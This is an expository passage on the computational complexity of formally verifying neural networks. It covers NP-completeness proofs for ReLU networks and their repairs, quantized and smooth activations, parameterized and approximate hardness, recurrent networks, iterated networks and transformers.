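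In this example, suppose the certificate from the membership proof specifies that only ReLU(a − 1/2) and ReLU(1/2 − b) are active. The output then simplifies to 2/3 × (a − b), and a linear program that constrains the output to be at least 2/3 returns a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.

The eight clauses that contain A, B and C with every combination of negations form an unsatisfiable formula. The corresponding network has 32 units. Its maximum is 7/3 because any assignment makes exactly one clause false, while a satisfiable formula with eight clauses would reach 8/3.

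A formula is satisfiable exactly when its network can output m/3. If we forbid outputs of m/3 or more, any counterexample can be rounded to a satisfying assignment, and a proof of safety shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether the network is safe is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, then in every proof system some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

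Soltanalian also checked the identity numerically on 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 units. Each time, an independent optimiser found the predicted maximum to within 10^−14.

The network is a constant factor larger than the formula, apart from the space needed to name its connections. Therefore, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm verifies every ReLU network of size s in time 2^(s^0.99), which is the same kind of bound as for reachability.

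Other NP-hard problems translate even more directly. Soltanalian notes that ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) equals the distance between x and y. A network with one input per vertex of a graph and two ReLU units per link can add up these distances over all the links. Its maximum output is the largest number of links that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups.

### The first proofs and their repair

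Guy Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof but saw no reason to doubt the result.

To prove membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that an unsafe network always has a counterexample short enough to write down. Using the activation pattern as the certificate avoids this problem and also supplies the missing argument. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives that argument in full. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so every unsafe network has a short counterexample.

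The gap in the hardness proof concerned fractional inputs. The 2017 network included a component that was supposed to reject any input not close to 0 or 1. For a tolerance of 0.1, it computes ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), and the specification accepts results between 0 and 0.1. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, so the component wrongly accepts that input, and it also accepts every other input from 0 to 1.

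The reduction fails if the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. The network represents a clause by 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the values of the clause's three literals. If every input is 1/2, then s is 1.5 and every clause counts as true, so the reduction would classify every formula as satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty component with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the hardness proof differently in an extended version of their paper, but the gap in the membership proof remained.

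Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m hidden units. It adds up the distance of each input from 1/2 and subtracts ReLU(1 − s) for each clause, where s is the sum of the values of the clause's literals. The distances add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause then subtracts 1. The output is therefore n/2 exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment.

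The problem is also NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive fractions c and d. It remains NP-hard if no unit has more than two inputs with non-zero weights. Sälzer and Lange observe that networks in practical use easily meet these conditions. So shallow depth and simple weights do not make every instance easy to verify. Because these results concern the worst case, they are not evidence that trained networks are hard to verify.

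The 2022 version extends membership in NP to networks with any *piecewise linear* activation function, meaning one whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The certificate then records which piece each unit is on.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth function, such as the *sigmoid*, e^z/(e^z + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. These functions have no straight pieces, so fixing a pattern no longer produces a linear program.

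Verification appears to become harder when the activation function is a non-linear polynomial such as z². Wurm (2023) shows in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* that for every such polynomial, the problem is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Wurm also shows that verification is at least as hard as everything in this class when the activation function is the exponential or one of various sigmoid-like functions.

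It is not clear that any algorithm can verify every sigmoid network. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order. *Tarski's exponential function problem* is whether this is still possible when the statements may also include the exponential function. The problem dates from the 1950s and was still open in 2023, when Isac, Zohar and colleagues published *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They prove that it is equivalent to the question of whether an algorithm can verify every network that uses ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic function ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

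One direction of the equivalence is straightforward because the sigmoid is defined by exponentials, so any question about such a network is a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. The other direction holds because questions about these networks can express exponentials and products. For example, logarithms turn products into sums, which a network can compute.

According to *Verisig* (2018), verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. *Verisig* also proves decidability without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that the problem is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, when the verifier may be wrong about outputs within a small margin of the forbidden region.

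A real computer only approximates a sigmoid, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The network therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and a verifier could in principle run it on all of them, so the problem is decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's question. But an image of 784 pixels with 8 bits each has 2^6272 possible values, a number with 1,889 digits.

### Finite arithmetic

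Engineers often *quantize* a network, storing its numbers in only a few bits, so that it runs faster and uses less memory. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), a quantized unit computes its sum in whole numbers, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to a range such as 0 to 255.

Rounding can change the answer to a verification question. For example, the exact sum of 0.4 and 0.4 is above 0.5, but rounding each number to the nearest whole number before adding gives 0. Henzinger and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited tiny numerical errors to construct counterexamples for a network as it ran on a computer, even though its exact version had been proved robust. A verifier that reasons about exact real numbers is therefore not sound for the program that runs.

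The problem stays NP-complete in finite arithmetic, as Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. Membership in NP becomes easier to prove, because the input now has a fixed number of bits and can serve as the certificate. The hardness proof carries over because its network needs only numbers such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which even very coarse arithmetic can store.

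Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, but their version of the problem differs in two ways. The specification may refer to individual bits of the output, using "and", "or" and "not" on whole strings of bits. The number of bits per value, called the *bit-width*, is also part of the instance and is written in binary. A width of 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits to write, but each value then has more than a million bits. The bit-width thus acts as a succinct description, so an input can be exponentially longer than the instance describing the network.

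The proof uses these long values to encode the formula game from the table of classes, in which one player tries to make a formula true whatever the other does. An example is the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x". The variable x has two possible values, so each output has two bits, the first for the case x = 0 and the second for x = 1. The network always outputs 01 for x. Because y may depend on x, the network can output any two bits for y, and its input determines which. The specification requires the two outputs to differ in both positions. The output 10 for y meets this requirement, so the statement is true.

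Reversing the order gives "there is a y that differs from every x". Now y must be the same in both cases, so the network is built to output only 00 or 11 for it. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is false. Each further "for every" variable doubles the number of cases, and so the bit-width. With 20 such variables the outputs have 1,048,576 bits, but the instance remains short.

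Alsmann and colleagues say that this theorem has been widely misunderstood. They show how the complexity of finding a violation depends on the arithmetic and the specification.

| Arithmetic | Linear constraints | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, bit-width given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
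| Floating-point, bit-width given in binary, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, all widths given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

Fixed-point numbers keep the binary point in one place, whereas floating-point numbers include an exponent that moves it. For fixed-point arithmetic, the proof of membership in PSPACE uses a machine that reads the input and output values one bit at a time, starting with the least significant bit. It mainly has to store the carry from each sum. The machine has exponentially many states but a short description, so the problem becomes succinct reachability. With floating-point numbers, the machine may have to shift one value a long way before adding it to another. If the exponent can be large, this can require storing exponentially many bits, and whether the problem is still in PSPACE is open.

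The two papers explain the jump to PSPACE differently, and the table suggests that neither explanation is complete. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the jump to the quantized network, because satisfiability for the bit-level logic is only NP-complete by itself. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language. The jump requires both bit-level specifications and a bit-width written in binary. The problem remains NP-complete with bit-level specifications if the network is already quantized, and with a bit-width written in binary if the constraints are linear.

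A network on a real chip uses a fixed bit-width such as 8 or 16, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on how hard that network is to verify. Quantization can still make verification harder in practice, because rounding turns the two straight pieces of ReLU into a staircase, which can have 256 steps in an 8-bit unit. Methods based on linear programming then lose most of their advantage. Henzinger and colleagues instead used a SAT solver on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. The solver settled every robustness question at the smallest perturbation they tested, but only 56% when the perturbation was four times as large.

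## Theorems on restricted, approximate and noisy versions of the network problem

The networks in the NP-completeness proof have one input for every variable of a formula, and their weights are chosen to encode that formula. The verifier must also give an exact answer. Relaxing any of these conditions might make verification easy.

### Few inputs

Most of the 2^n activation patterns of a network with n units may never occur. Suppose the network has two inputs and one hidden layer. Each unit switches between inactive and active along a straight line in the input plane. If the plane already contains k lines, a new line crosses each of them at most once, so it passes through at most k + 1 pieces and cuts each in two. So n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) pieces, which is 5,051 for 100 units. The activation pattern is the same throughout a piece, so linear programming can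 check each piece in polynomial time.

With d inputs the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the number of pieces is at most on the order of n^d.

| Inputs | Most pieces with 20 units | With 100 units | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| 5 | 21,700 | about 79 million | about 8 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 616,666 | about 2 × 10^13 | about 3 × 10^23 |
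| No limit | 1,048,576 | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) based an algorithm on this count. The algorithm lists the pieces by a known method, without trying all 2^n patterns, so its running time is polynomial in n for any fixed number of inputs. The paper is mainly about controllers, which may have only a few inputs, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The algorithm can also check that a controller never takes a system out of a given region in one step, which would make "the state is in this region" an inductive invariant.

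Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give a similar algorithm for deeper networks in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Within each piece, the sums in the next layer are linear functions of the input, so this layer cuts the piece along further straight boundaries. With h hidden layers of n units, the number of pieces is at most on the order of n^(hd).

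This approach doesn't help with images. For 784 inputs and a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the upper bound on the number of pieces is nearly 2^1000.

### The number of inputs in the exponent

This method scales poorly even with ten inputs, because doubling the number of units multiplies the upper bound on the number of pieces by about a thousand. A running time of f(d) times a polynomial whose exponent does not depend on d would be much better, and a problem with such an algorithm is called *fixed-parameter tractable*. The function f may grow very quickly, but for any d, doubling the number of units multiplies the running time by a constant such as 4 or 8.

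*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) gives an algorithm of this kind for the related problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. The 2026 paper shows that verification is W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, so it probably has no such algorithm.

The standard W[1]-hard problem is to find a clique, a set of k vertices all linked to one another, like the 300 Facebook friends in the first section. With N vertices, trying every set of k takes about N^k steps, and no known algorithm removes k from the exponent. If a problem is W[1]-hard, a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques.

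The proof needs a network with about k inputs, however large the graph is, so each input has to select one vertex out of many. In the version of the problem that Froese and colleagues use, each vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and every vertex has a whole number as its label. For a vertex with label w, three units together compute a spike:

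ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1)

This spike equals 1 when x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For each link between vertices v and w, three more units compute a spike that is twice as wide and peaks when the two inputs add up to v + w. The vertex labels come from a list in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, so the sum of two labels identifies the link.

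For example, let the red vertices be 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. Suppose the graph has the links 1–4, 1–13 and 4–13. The input (1, 4, 13) produces three vertex spikes and three link spikes, so the output is 6. If we delete the link 4–13, no input gives more than 5. An output above 5 would need a vertex spike for every colour and a link spike for every pair of colours, so the selected vertices would form a three-vertex clique, which the graph no longer has.

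Froese and colleagues also proved that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, which would make listing the pieces essentially the best possible method. That proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the result has been unsupported since October 2026. The proof of W[1]-hardness does not use the hypothesis, and it rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm as long as W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable, which theorists widely believe. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that W[1] contains such problems, but this may be true anyway.

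Extra layers appear to make the problem harder. With h hidden layers it is W[h]-hard, where W[1], W[2] and so on are classes, each containing the one before, that theorists believe are all different. If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even for a network with one input. The proof encodes k whole numbers as the digits of one long input number, and successive layers extract them one at a time. So unless P = NP, fixing the number of inputs guarantees polynomial time only if the depth is fixed too.

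### Two-level lattice networks

Some architectures are easier to verify because their linear pieces are easy to find. A *two-level lattice network* computes a maximum of minimums of linear functions, such as max(min(x₁, x₂), 1 − x₁). Its output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal, so N linear functions give at most N(N − 1)/2 boundaries, one for each pair. Within each region between the boundaries, the order of the N values is fixed, so the output equals a single linear function. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this to verify such networks in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed.

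Any ReLU network can be rewritten as a lattice network, but the lattice network needs a separate entry for each linear function that appears in its output, and some deep networks have exponentially many. The theorem makes verification efficient relative to the size of the lattice network, which may be exponential in the size of the original.

### Very narrow networks

The *width* of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with one input between 0 and 1, small width and any number of layers.

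Networks of width 1 are easy to verify. Each layer applies a monotone function to a single number, so the network's output is monotone in its input. With L hidden layers, the output has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and a verifier can list them all.

The problem is already NP-complete at width 4. The single input encodes a whole assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "A true, B false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16. Numbers starting with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those starting with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, which leaves a gap where the network's output can change gradually. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network's output is continuous.

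For each clause, the network repeatedly reads the first digit, records whether it makes the clause true, and moves it to the end of the number. After all n digits have been moved, the number is back in its original form, ready for the next clause. Three units per layer are enough for this if the input is a proper encoding.

An input such as 0.6 encodes no assignment, so the network also has to detect improper inputs. Bournez and colleagues start from a function that removes the first base-4 digit if it is 1 or 3, by computing 4x − 1 or 4x − 3, and otherwise outputs 1. Repeatedly applying it takes 7/16 to 3/4 and then to 0, while 0.6 goes to 1 and stays there. After n applications, only the 2^n proper encodings give 0.

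This function jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, using very steep slopes. The approximation gives some false zeros, all of them close to encodings with too few digits. A filter supplies the missing digits, and the slopes are steep enough that the remaining error cannot cause a false clause to be missed. The fourth unit carries the result of the test to the last layer, which adds it to the number of false clauses. Some input gives exactly 0 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise every output is at least 1/2.

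The complexity for widths 2 and 3 is open, and Bournez and colleagues conjecture that width 2 is already NP-hard.

These constructions need extreme precision. For ten variables and 40 clauses, the steepest slope in the width-4 network is 2^4924. On real hardware, a network with a single 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible input values, so a verifier can try them all.

### Approximate answers

Froese and colleagues showed in 2025 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of a network's highest output within a constant factor. For example, if we subtract 5 from the output of the three-colour clique network, the maximum is 1 when the clique exists and at most 0 when it does not. Even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a million distinguishes a positive maximum from one of 0 or less.

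This argument works only because the maximum is so close to 0, where an error factor allows almost no error at all. Hardness for absolute errors needs a stronger theorem, which Johan Håstad published in 2001. He proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which no assignment makes more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses true. (A random assignment makes 7/8 of them true on average.)

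Bournez and colleagues apply this theorem to width-4 networks that count the false clauses in a formula. If the formula has m clauses, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum output of 0 from one of nearly m/8. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within m/17 of the true minimum.

Another useful quantity is the *Lipschitz constant*, the highest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a classifier's score for the digit 7 exceeds its score for the digit 3 by 1, and the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores is 5. Then no change to the input smaller than 0.2 can make the score for 3 exceed the score for 7.

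Froese and colleagues prove that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard and W[1]-hard with one hidden layer, for all the usual ways of measuring distance. With two hidden layers, even estimating it within any factor is NP-hard. Passing the reduced output of the clique network through one more ReLU unit shows why. If there is no clique, the result is 0 everywhere and so is the constant, but if there is one, the result rises to 1 somewhere, which makes the constant positive. Unless P = NP, any fast method that always gives a valid upper limit on the constant must therefore be arbitrarily far off for some networks.

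The constant is easier to compute for an *input-convex* network, in which no weight after the first layer is negative, so the output can only bend upwards. If we measure a change in the input by adding up the changes to all d inputs, 2d linear programs are enough. If we use the largest change to any one input, as in the robustness example with handwritten digits, the method needs 2^d linear programs. Froese and colleagues report that for ordinary straight-line distance, computing the constant exactly is W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, but estimating it to within, say, 1% is fixed-parameter tractable.

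### Counting violations

If a network is not perfectly safe, it can be useful to know how many inputs violate the specification. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting the assignments that make a formula true. Bournez and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete at width 3. In their proof, they count only among the 2^n inputs that encode assignments, where each satisfying assignment produces exactly one violation. They leave open whether the result extends to all inputs between 0 and 1, because their filter can map several inputs to the same assignment.

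The proportion of inputs that cause violations is much easier to estimate roughly. Testing 10,000 random inputs usually gives it to within one percentage point, whatever the size of the network. But such a test cannot prove safety, because it can miss rare violations.

### Noise in the weights

The hard networks so far have carefully chosen weights, so small random changes might make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this with *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary chooses a problem, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Whatever problem the adversary chooses, the simplex method is fast on average on the noisy versions, so its slow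 cases are rare among easy ones.

Soltanalian proved that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks has polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and theorists generally assume that it does not contain NP. The noisy version is made by adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to each weight and bias, then limiting the results to the range from −2 to 2 and rounding them to a fixed number of binary digits. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1.

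The proof combines the network built from clauses in the previous section with Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For 600 clauses, the network's maximum output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. If the safety threshold is 190, noise can change the answer only by moving the output by at least 10.

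Soltanalian bounds how far a change in each parameter can move the output, whatever the input. These bounds add up to at most 23 per clause, or 13,800 for a formula with 600 clauses. The average size of the noise in one parameter is about 0.0004, so the average total effect of the noise is at most about 5.4. The total is rarely far from its average because it is a sum of many small independent effects. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, which is e^(−75) for 600 clauses. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore almost always give the right answer about the original formula.

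This works at a fixed noise level because the margin and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses. If an unsatisfiable formula had an assignment with only one false clause, the margin would stay at 1/6, and the effect of the noise would exceed it in a long enough formula. Soltanalian compared the two cases using up to 128 copies of an eight-clause network, and measured the noise level at which the bounds guaranteed the right answer half the time. This level stayed between 0.0011 and 0.0012 when every copy had a false clause, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one copy did.

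The theorem shows that most networks near the constructed ones are also hard to verify, so hard networks are not just isolated points. The nearby networks remain hard because the noise is too weak to erase the encoded formula. The theorem does not show that training ever produces a network near the constructed ones. Soltanalian also notes that it does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs, or for those in which only a few units can switch between active and inactive over the allowed inputs.

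### Trained networks

None of these theorems covers the average trained network, because the hardness proofs all construct networks that encode formulas or graphs. Experts believe that some cryptographic problems are hard on average, but a network that encodes one of them is also a special construction.

To prove that trained networks are usually easy to verify, one would have to find a property that makes them easy to verify and show that training produces it. One candidate is that the network has few linear pieces and a verifier can list them quickly. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. They suggest designing the architecture or the training process so that the network is easy to verify.

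## Theorems on networks that run repeatedly and on transformers

The networks in the last two sections ran once on each input. Many networks run repeatedly, and each run depends on the results of earlier ones. A driver-assistance network, for example, may use a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead to set how hard the car brakes. Braking changes both numbers, and the network reads the new values a fraction of a second later. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. A language model outputs one *token*, a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

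A property such as "the car never hits the one in front" concerns whole runs, but checking one pass only shows what the network does next. One pass is enough if the verifier has an inductive invariant, because it then only has to check that a single step preserves the invariant. Otherwise it must reason about long sequences of passes, which can be as hard to predict as the runs of a finite-state system. Bollig notes that controller specifications also tend to mix timing with arithmetic, for example by requiring a variable that reaches a critical threshold to fall below it again soon.

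### Recurrent networks as finite automata

A recurrent network that carries D numbers of k bits each has kD bits of memory, and so at most 2^(kD) states. Its current state and the next input symbol determine its next state. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that such a network is a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol per transition. Three one-bit numbers give eight states, as many as the lock has. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, a network has up to 2^65,536 states, a number with 19,729 digits.

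Deciding whether any input sequence leads to a bad state is a case of succinct reachability, because the network is a short description of its automaton. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. The shortest sequence that leads to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2^(kD) symbols.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for *state-space models*, a kind of recurrent network that some language models use. Their proof turns a formula of linear temporal logic into a network with one or two layers for each part of the formula, which compute whether that part is true at the current position. Because the network can carry information only forwards, and "next" and "until" refer to the future, it reads the sequence backwards. The network accepts some sequence exactly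 when the formula is satisfiable, and six bits per number are enough for this construction.

The problem becomes undecidable if the numbers may have unlimited bits. Alsmann and Lange show that it stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, to about 20 bits for a million symbols and 40 for a trillion. A counter that changes by at most 1 per symbol fits into that many bits, and a machine with two such counters can simulate any Turing machine.

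### Time limits in unary and binary

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, vary the length of the run instead. They study ReLU networks that turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, with at most four units in each hidden layer. The output of each pass is the input to the next. Given a region of allowed starting points, a forbidden region and a time limit T, the problem is to decide whether some run enters the forbidden region within T passes.

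| Time limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

*Unary* notation writes a number as that many strokes, so a limit of a million passes takes a million strokes, compared with 20 digits in binary. Replaying a million passes takes equally long either way, but complexity theory measures time against the length of the instance. When T is in unary, the instance is at least as long as the run, so a verifier can replay a counterexample in polynomial time. The replay can take exponential time when T is in binary, because each extra digit doubles the run.

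The binary version is probably harder than succinct reachability, which is PSPACE-complete, because the networks compute with exact fractions. A starting point can have exponentially many digits, and a run of exponential length can read all of them, so the certificate for a violation may be exponentially long. Since NP differs from NEXP, the binary version provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

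The hardness proofs turn a Turing machine into a network. The network stores the tape as two numbers in base 4, one for the squares left of the head and one for the square under the head and those to its right. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, and a 1 becomes the digit 3, which leaves the same gaps between encodings as in the width-4 network of the previous section.

Suppose the squares from the head rightwards hold 1, 0, 1, which gives 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. The square just left of the head holds 0, which gives 0.1, or 1/4. If the machine moves one square to the right without changing the tape, the network must move a digit 3 from the front of one number to the front of the other:

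- right-hand number: 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4;
- left-hand number: (1/4 + 3)/4 = 13/16, which is 0.31 in base 4.

The first few digits of the right-hand number also record the machine's control state. The third number is working space.

The fourth number deals with inputs that encode no tape. A region given by linear constraints has no gaps, so it may include numbers such as 0.2 in base 4, which are not valid encodings. A ReLU network cannot first convert every point of such a region into a valid encoding without mapping them all to the same one, because the network is continuous and the set of valid encodings is full of gaps. The network therefore checks each digit just before the simulated machine reads it. If the digit is not 1 or 3, the fourth number rises above 0 and never falls back. The forbidden region requires this number to be 0, so an invalid input can count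 as a violation only if the machine never reads its invalid digits.

With no time limit, the run reaches the forbidden region exactly when the Turing machine halts, so the problem is undecidable. This holds even when only one starting point is allowed. Estimating the network's lowest output to within any fixed error smaller than 1/4 is also undecidable without a time limit.

### Why undecidability needs unlimited precision

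Each square of the tape takes two bits in this encoding, so a tape that can grow without limit needs numbers with unlimited bits. Rounding quickly destroys the simulation, because each move of the head multiplies one of the numbers, and any error in it, by 4. An error of 2^−53, about the size of a double-precision rounding error, grows to 1/2 after 26 moves in the same direction.

On a real computer, four 64-bit numbers have at most 2^256 combinations, so reachability is decidable. Bournez and colleagues also suspect, but have not proved, that the problem becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, since such networks cannot move later digits to the front.

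To simulate a general-purpose computer, networks with whole-number weights need numbers of unlimited size instead of fractions of unlimited length. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, consider a controller in a loop with a *plant*, the physical system it controls. Their plant only returns the controller's output as the next state. The state is three numbers: two counters and the line number of the current instruction. An instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is 0. A network with six hidden layers carries out one instruction per pass, so deciding whether the system reaches the line "stop" is the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is undecidable.

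With two 32-bit counters, a 100-line program would have at most 100 × 2^64 states, so the problem would be decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann show that even with unlimited counters, a search eventually finds a violation if there is one, provided that finite automata can describe the plant. If the system is safe, this search may never end.

### Transformers that count

Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, *attention* lets every position collect information from other positions. It scores each of them, and the usual *softmax* rule then averages their information with weights proportional to e^score. Small ReLU networks, or similar ones, process the result at each position.

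Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified transformer with *unique hard attention*, in which each position copies information only from the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. A *mask* can restrict attention to earlier positions. The transformer reads the whole input at once and either accepts or rejects it. The problem is to decide whether it accepts any input. To verify a safety property, one would build the transformer to accept exactly the inputs that violate the property.

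A recurrent network must remember whatever it will need later, but a transformer can look back at the input. It can therefore check a very long text with few bits per position. One of the authors' examples accepts only texts that count from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a # after each number:

0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#

At each #, the transformer uses attention to find the previous # and checks that the number has increased by exactly 1. It also checks that each letter is allowed to follow the previous one. An accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With 20-bit numbers, an accepted text would have about 23 million symbols, but the transformer would need only a few more units and layers for each extra bit.

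The next step is to write many such sequences one after another. Each is a snapshot of a Turing machine's tape, with the N-bit numbers serving as addresses for 2^N squares. To check a square, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent position with the same address, which is the same square one snapshot earlier. If each bit of an address is +1 or −1, for example, multiplying two addresses bit by bit and adding the results gives N only when the addresses match, so the matching position gets the highest score. The transformer then checks that the new symbol follows from the machine's table.

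The proof for linear temporal logic also compared snapshots, but it used the operator "next" about once for every square. The transformer proof needs only N bits to find any of 2^N squares. A transformer of polynomial size can therefore check a computation that uses exponential memory, and it accepts some input exactly when that computation accepts, so the problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

The Turing machine could be a binary counter that uses all 2^N squares. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, and the shortest accepted text contains a snapshot of every step. For N = 10, that text has more than 2^1024 symbols. If an automaton accepts anything, it accepts some text with fewer symbols than it has states, so an automaton for this task would need more than 2^1024 states. A recurrent network would need more than 1,024 bits of memory. Each extra address bit doubles the memory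 the recurrent network needs but makes the transformer only slightly larger.

The problem is also in EXPSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any such transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic that is at most exponentially longer, and an algorithm can then use memory polynomial in the formula's length to test whether it is satisfiable. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete too, and this is the problem to solve when checking that a smaller model is equivalent to the one it would replace.

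An EXPSPACE-complete problem, like an EXPTIME-complete one, provably has no polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance. Such an algorithm would use only polynomial memory, and any polynomial-memory algorithm for the problem would put all of EXPSPACE inside PSPACE, which is provably smaller. The claim that the problem takes doubly exponential time still depends on an unproved assumption.

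The theorem may not apply to the softmax transformers used in practice. According to *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025), hard-attention transformers can simulate softmax transformers of fixed precision and width. These softmax transformers are therefore no more powerful, and may be easier to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct softmax transformers are. They also suggest looking for transformers that cannot hold large counters. For example, if every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties towards the left, the problem is in NEXP.

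### What a context limit changes

No computer can store a text of 2^1024 symbols. Theorists usually let a transformer read inputs of any length, but real language models have a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens that they can process at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as a typical size.

Suppose inputs have at most L tokens, where L is given in unary. Then deciding whether some prompt violates the specification is in NP. A nondeterministic machine can guess the prompt and run the model on it in polynomial time, because each layer compares at most L² pairs of positions. The problem is still in NP if the model generates a long answer, as long as the prompt and answer together fit in the context window, because the model then runs at most L times. If the tokens are sampled at random, the certificate can include the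 answer as well as the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, there are about 10^1,280,000 possible prompts of full length. Each takes only about half a megabyte to store, so a counterexample is easy to check. Finding a violation is still NP-hard in general, as it is for a single pass through a ReLU network.

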